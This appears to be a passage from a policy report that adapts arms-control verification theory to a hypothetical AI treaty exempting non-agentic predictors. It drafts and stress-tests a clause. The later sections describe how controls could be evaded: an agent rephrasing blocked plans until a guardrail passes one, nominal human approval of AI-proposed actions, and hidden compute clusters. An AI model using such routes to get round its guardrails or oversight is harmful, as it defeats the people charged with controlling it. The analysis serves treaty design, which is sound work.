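
Coe and Vaynman argue that because arms races are expensive, rivals should prefer an agreed limit that leaves both richer. The obstacle they identify is that the monitoring needed to detect cheating can also expose other secrets.

They model one state that could arm secretly and another that watches it. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat if

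[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *L* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and *d* is the chance that the watching state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *L* is the value the deal creates, which would be lost if it collapsed, *G* is the cheat's gain from success, and *c* is the cost of the programme. The deal collapses if the programme succeeds or if the watching state detects it, so both chances appear on the left.

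Suppose *L* is 20, *G* is 100 and *c* is 1 (invented numbers). If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state must be able to detect it about 39 per cent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the required detection rate rises to about 94 per cent. Programmes that succeed quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

A state will accept only limited monitoring, because beyond some point its rival could learn enough to attack or out-arm it. A deal is possible only if monitoring can deter cheating without revealing that much.

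Iraq shows what happens when there is no such overlap. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the visits would help the United States overthrow him, and American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

Antarctic stations held few secrets, so opening them to inspectors risked little. This applies the model to a case the paper does not study. The effects of inspection and of military interest are also hard to separate here, because the same lack of military activity made bases unattractive and inspectors harmless. In 1962, by contrast, American spy satellites were militarily valuable and carried secret cameras that inspection could have exposed.

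### Technologies that resist agreement

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They asked how easily outsiders can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, but that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

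| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970: agreements fairly easy to check | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

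Their account of early satellites strengthens the case for interest as the explanation. American intelligence could generally identify what Soviet satellites were for, and officials relied on this ability when they left verification out of the Outer Space Treaty. If this is right, Gore's 1962 claim that no workable line separated military from civilian space activity was weaker than it sounded. But the evidence is mostly about telling weapons from scientific satellites, and a military reconnaissance camera may look much like one used for mapping.

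The line between civilian and military uses became harder to draw from the 1970s, as crewed spaceflight turned to space stations and later the shuttle. These civilian craft could approach and dock with other spacecraft in many ways, which made military uses harder to spot, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States said the shuttle was civilian but could not find a way to prove it.

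Vaynman and Volpe say that no limits on building weapons in space have followed the 1967 treaty, but this overlooks the 1972 ban on space-based missile defences. That ban lasted thirty years, so governments can sometimes agree on a narrow rule about features even in the hardest category.

They put AI in that category too, because its military uses are hard to identify without access to the code and because it is spreading through armies and economies. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. They acknowledge that, under this approach, others can respond only after the damage is done.

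### Which side AI resembles

An exemption for non-agentic AI requires inspectors to tell predictors from agents, rather than military systems from civilian ones. The same two problems remain, since a predictor can quickly become part of an agent and its records are full of users' secrets. The forbidden use is also valuable, and Scher notes that the leading companies are trying to automate their own researchers' work. In all these respects, AI is much more like orbit after 1970 than like Antarctica.

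Training the largest models is closer to the nuclear case because it requires thousands of specialised chips in buildings that governments can find. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of controlling who makes powerful predictors than what customers attach to them.

Six cases are too few to show how much each cause mattered, and they are not independent, since orbit and the Moon share a treaty and the same two dominant powers. None combines a highly valued forbidden use with strict wording and strong inspection, as an AI treaty would need to. Domestic politics may also matter. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

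The closest case outside space law and Antarctica is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets states without nuclear weapons enrich uranium and run reactors if they accept inspection. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspection would reassure Moscow. The treaty's record is good but incomplete, because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb.

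The six cases at least rule out some simple claims. Japan shows that a well-known definition is not enough. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit shows that inspection is not always necessary, and the mineral ban shows that a strict rule does not protect an undefined exemption.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is this report's own illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it. It assumes a treaty that already restricts AI agents and has a council of parties and a technical body with inspectors.

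1. The restrictions on AI agents do not apply to a system while it is on the technical body's register. A system includes the model and everything that turns its answers into actions, such as software, tools, accounts and standing instructions to staff, whoever supplies them.
2. A registered system may only (a) estimate how likely an event is, (b) explain or summarise evidence, or (c) block an action by an agent that this treaty separately permits, if the action risks a harm listed in the annex.
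3. A registered system may not act on the world in any other way. In particular, it may not send messages to third parties, spend money, run code outside its approved computers, control equipment, learn from the real-world results of its answers, or cause an action that no person has separately considered and chosen.
4. Paragraphs 2 and 3 apply whatever the operator's purpose, including research and defence.
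5. The technical body decides whether a system qualifies. No party may decide this for itself.
6. The operator must give inspectors continuing access to the whole system and its records. If inspectors report that they have lost access, the registration lapses until the technical body restores it.
7. Only a two-thirds vote of the council, with published votes and reasons, can widen this exemption, including by changing a definition. Silence, practice and failure to object cannot.

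### Reasons for these terms

The clause tests features and activities because outsiders can rarely prove a purpose, as the Russian surveys show. It covers the whole system because a harmless predictor can be part of an agent.

The list of banned acts is open, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, so nobody can defend an act by pointing out that the list omits it. The list of permitted uses is closed because developers will invent new uses faster than diplomats can discuss them. Some harmless uses will have to wait for a vote. The two lists overlap, but the bans are still needed because someone could describe an email to a stranger as an "explanation".

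Paragraph 5 avoids the space station's arrangement, in which each partner judges its own laboratory. Paragraph 6 follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty in making inspection a condition of the permission. The registration lapses without a vote, and the operator has to ask for its permission back, because accusers often lack the votes or the will to act. In Antarctica an accused consultative party can block a measure against itself, and NIPP's complaint about Washington suggests that governments may keep quiet even when they could object.

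A parallel version of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows most clearly why a decision needs to be recorded. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. Under this version, a mid-sized training run would count as approved if an agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency asked for more time. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

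The parallel draft also requires a two-thirds vote of its fifteen-member council to grant an exception, but only a simple majority of those voting to change a technical definition or a training limit. Ten members make a quorum, so six could raise the limit for everybody even when a single exception could not get the ten votes it needs. Paragraph 7 covers definitions for this reason.

### Testing the clause

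*The predictor in a loop.* The clause stops the app company's original scheme because the predictor, program and bank account are one system, and the program posts fake complaints that no person has separately chosen to post. An employee who approves fifty actions at a time also breaks the rule.

But the clause fails if she looks at each proposal for six seconds and always picks the one at the top. Formally, she has considered and chosen every action. Inspectors could check the records for suspiciously fast approvals, but the company could tell her to wait a minute before clicking. A company could also illegally run an unregistered copy, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100 chips.

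Paragraph 1 also creates a lot of paperwork. If 10,000 businesses connect their own software to one predictor, inspectors must register 10,000 systems. The technical body would probably have to approve standard arrangements in bulk, and some customers would then change theirs.

A predictor may serve as a guardrail that blocks the actions of an agent, such as a self-driving car, that the treaty permits for other reasons. Having a guardrail does not exempt the agent. The guardrail may block actions only to prevent listed harms, so its owner cannot turn it into a planner.

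The guardrail's weak point is that an agent can rephrase a blocked plan and try again. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 1,000 versions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000). The clause does not prevent this, so the treaty's rules on agents would have to limit repeated attempts.

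A laboratory that builds an agent and calls the work a scientific study of agency gets no exemption, because purpose is irrelevant under paragraph 4. The same rule applies to safety researchers who need agents for their experiments, so they would have to apply for permission under another part of the treaty.

The clause does not stop a laboratory from improving predictors in good faith and publishing methods that others use to build better agents. Limits on research might help, but those in the draft by Scher and colleagues would need changes. Their definition of methods for creating advanced models excludes anything that does not alter the model's parameters, such as prompting. The limits might therefore not cover work on the software that turns a finished model into an agent.

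Criminal penalties would deter many people inspectors could never catch. Scher guesses that such penalties would cut work on frontier AI to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Suppose a powerful party, such as the United States or China, announces that only physical movement counts as "acting on the world", so its software agents qualify for the exemption. Under paragraph 5 the announcement has no legal effect, and under paragraph 7 other governments' silence does not count as acceptance. No such rules applied when Gore defined "peaceful" in 1962.

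The protection is incomplete even in law, because the parties can agree on a new interpretation later, and their practice can be evidence of that agreement. Paragraph 7 only makes it harder to infer agreement from silence.

The practical weakness is worse, because the powerful party can shut out the inspectors, lose its registration and keep running the agents. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would let other parties respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military attacks on AI hardware, which it justifies as self-defence. Few governments would dare attack a nuclear-armed state's data centres, and this justification stretches the meaning of self-defence much as some military space policies do. The clause therefore fails this test against any state strong enough to ignore the consequences.

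### The cost of strict terms

Strict terms could also prevent an agreement. If India and the other seven delegations had insisted in 1966 that the treaty reserve orbit for peaceful purposes, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have refused. There might then have been no ban on nuclear weapons in orbit or on claiming territory in space. Japan accepted the narrower text because it wanted a treaty soon, which looks sensible in hindsight.

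Governments with valuable AI agents may likewise reject outside judges and continuous inspection. A treaty with no exemption could avoid that dispute. Coe and Vaynman point out that between the world wars, a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but states would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries. Scher and colleagues propose compute limits that apply to predictors as well as agents, which makes the limits easier to check but sacrifices some useful AI.

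Negotiators could instead make inspection less threatening. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two governments agreed in 1987 after American officials devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type and revealed nothing about the others.

An AI treaty could similarly put exempt predictors in separate buildings and use software that reports only violations. Scher and colleagues want parties to keep AI chips apart from other computers, and cite a 1991 treaty that kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites. A neutral inspectorate might also help, though the CIA penetrated the UN's inspection teams in Iraq.

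If negotiators still have to give something up, they should shorten the list of permitted uses before they weaken paragraphs 5 to 7. The council can add a use later, but companies and armies would resist losing a loose permission they had come to depend on.

The 1966 compromise is a poor model for going further than that. The space powers kept their satellite cameras and radios but gave up nuclear weapons in orbit, which were more dangerous. An AI treaty with a self-judging exemption could restrict the less dangerous systems and allow the more dangerous ones, because it would restrict agents in general but let each government exempt those it most wanted to keep.
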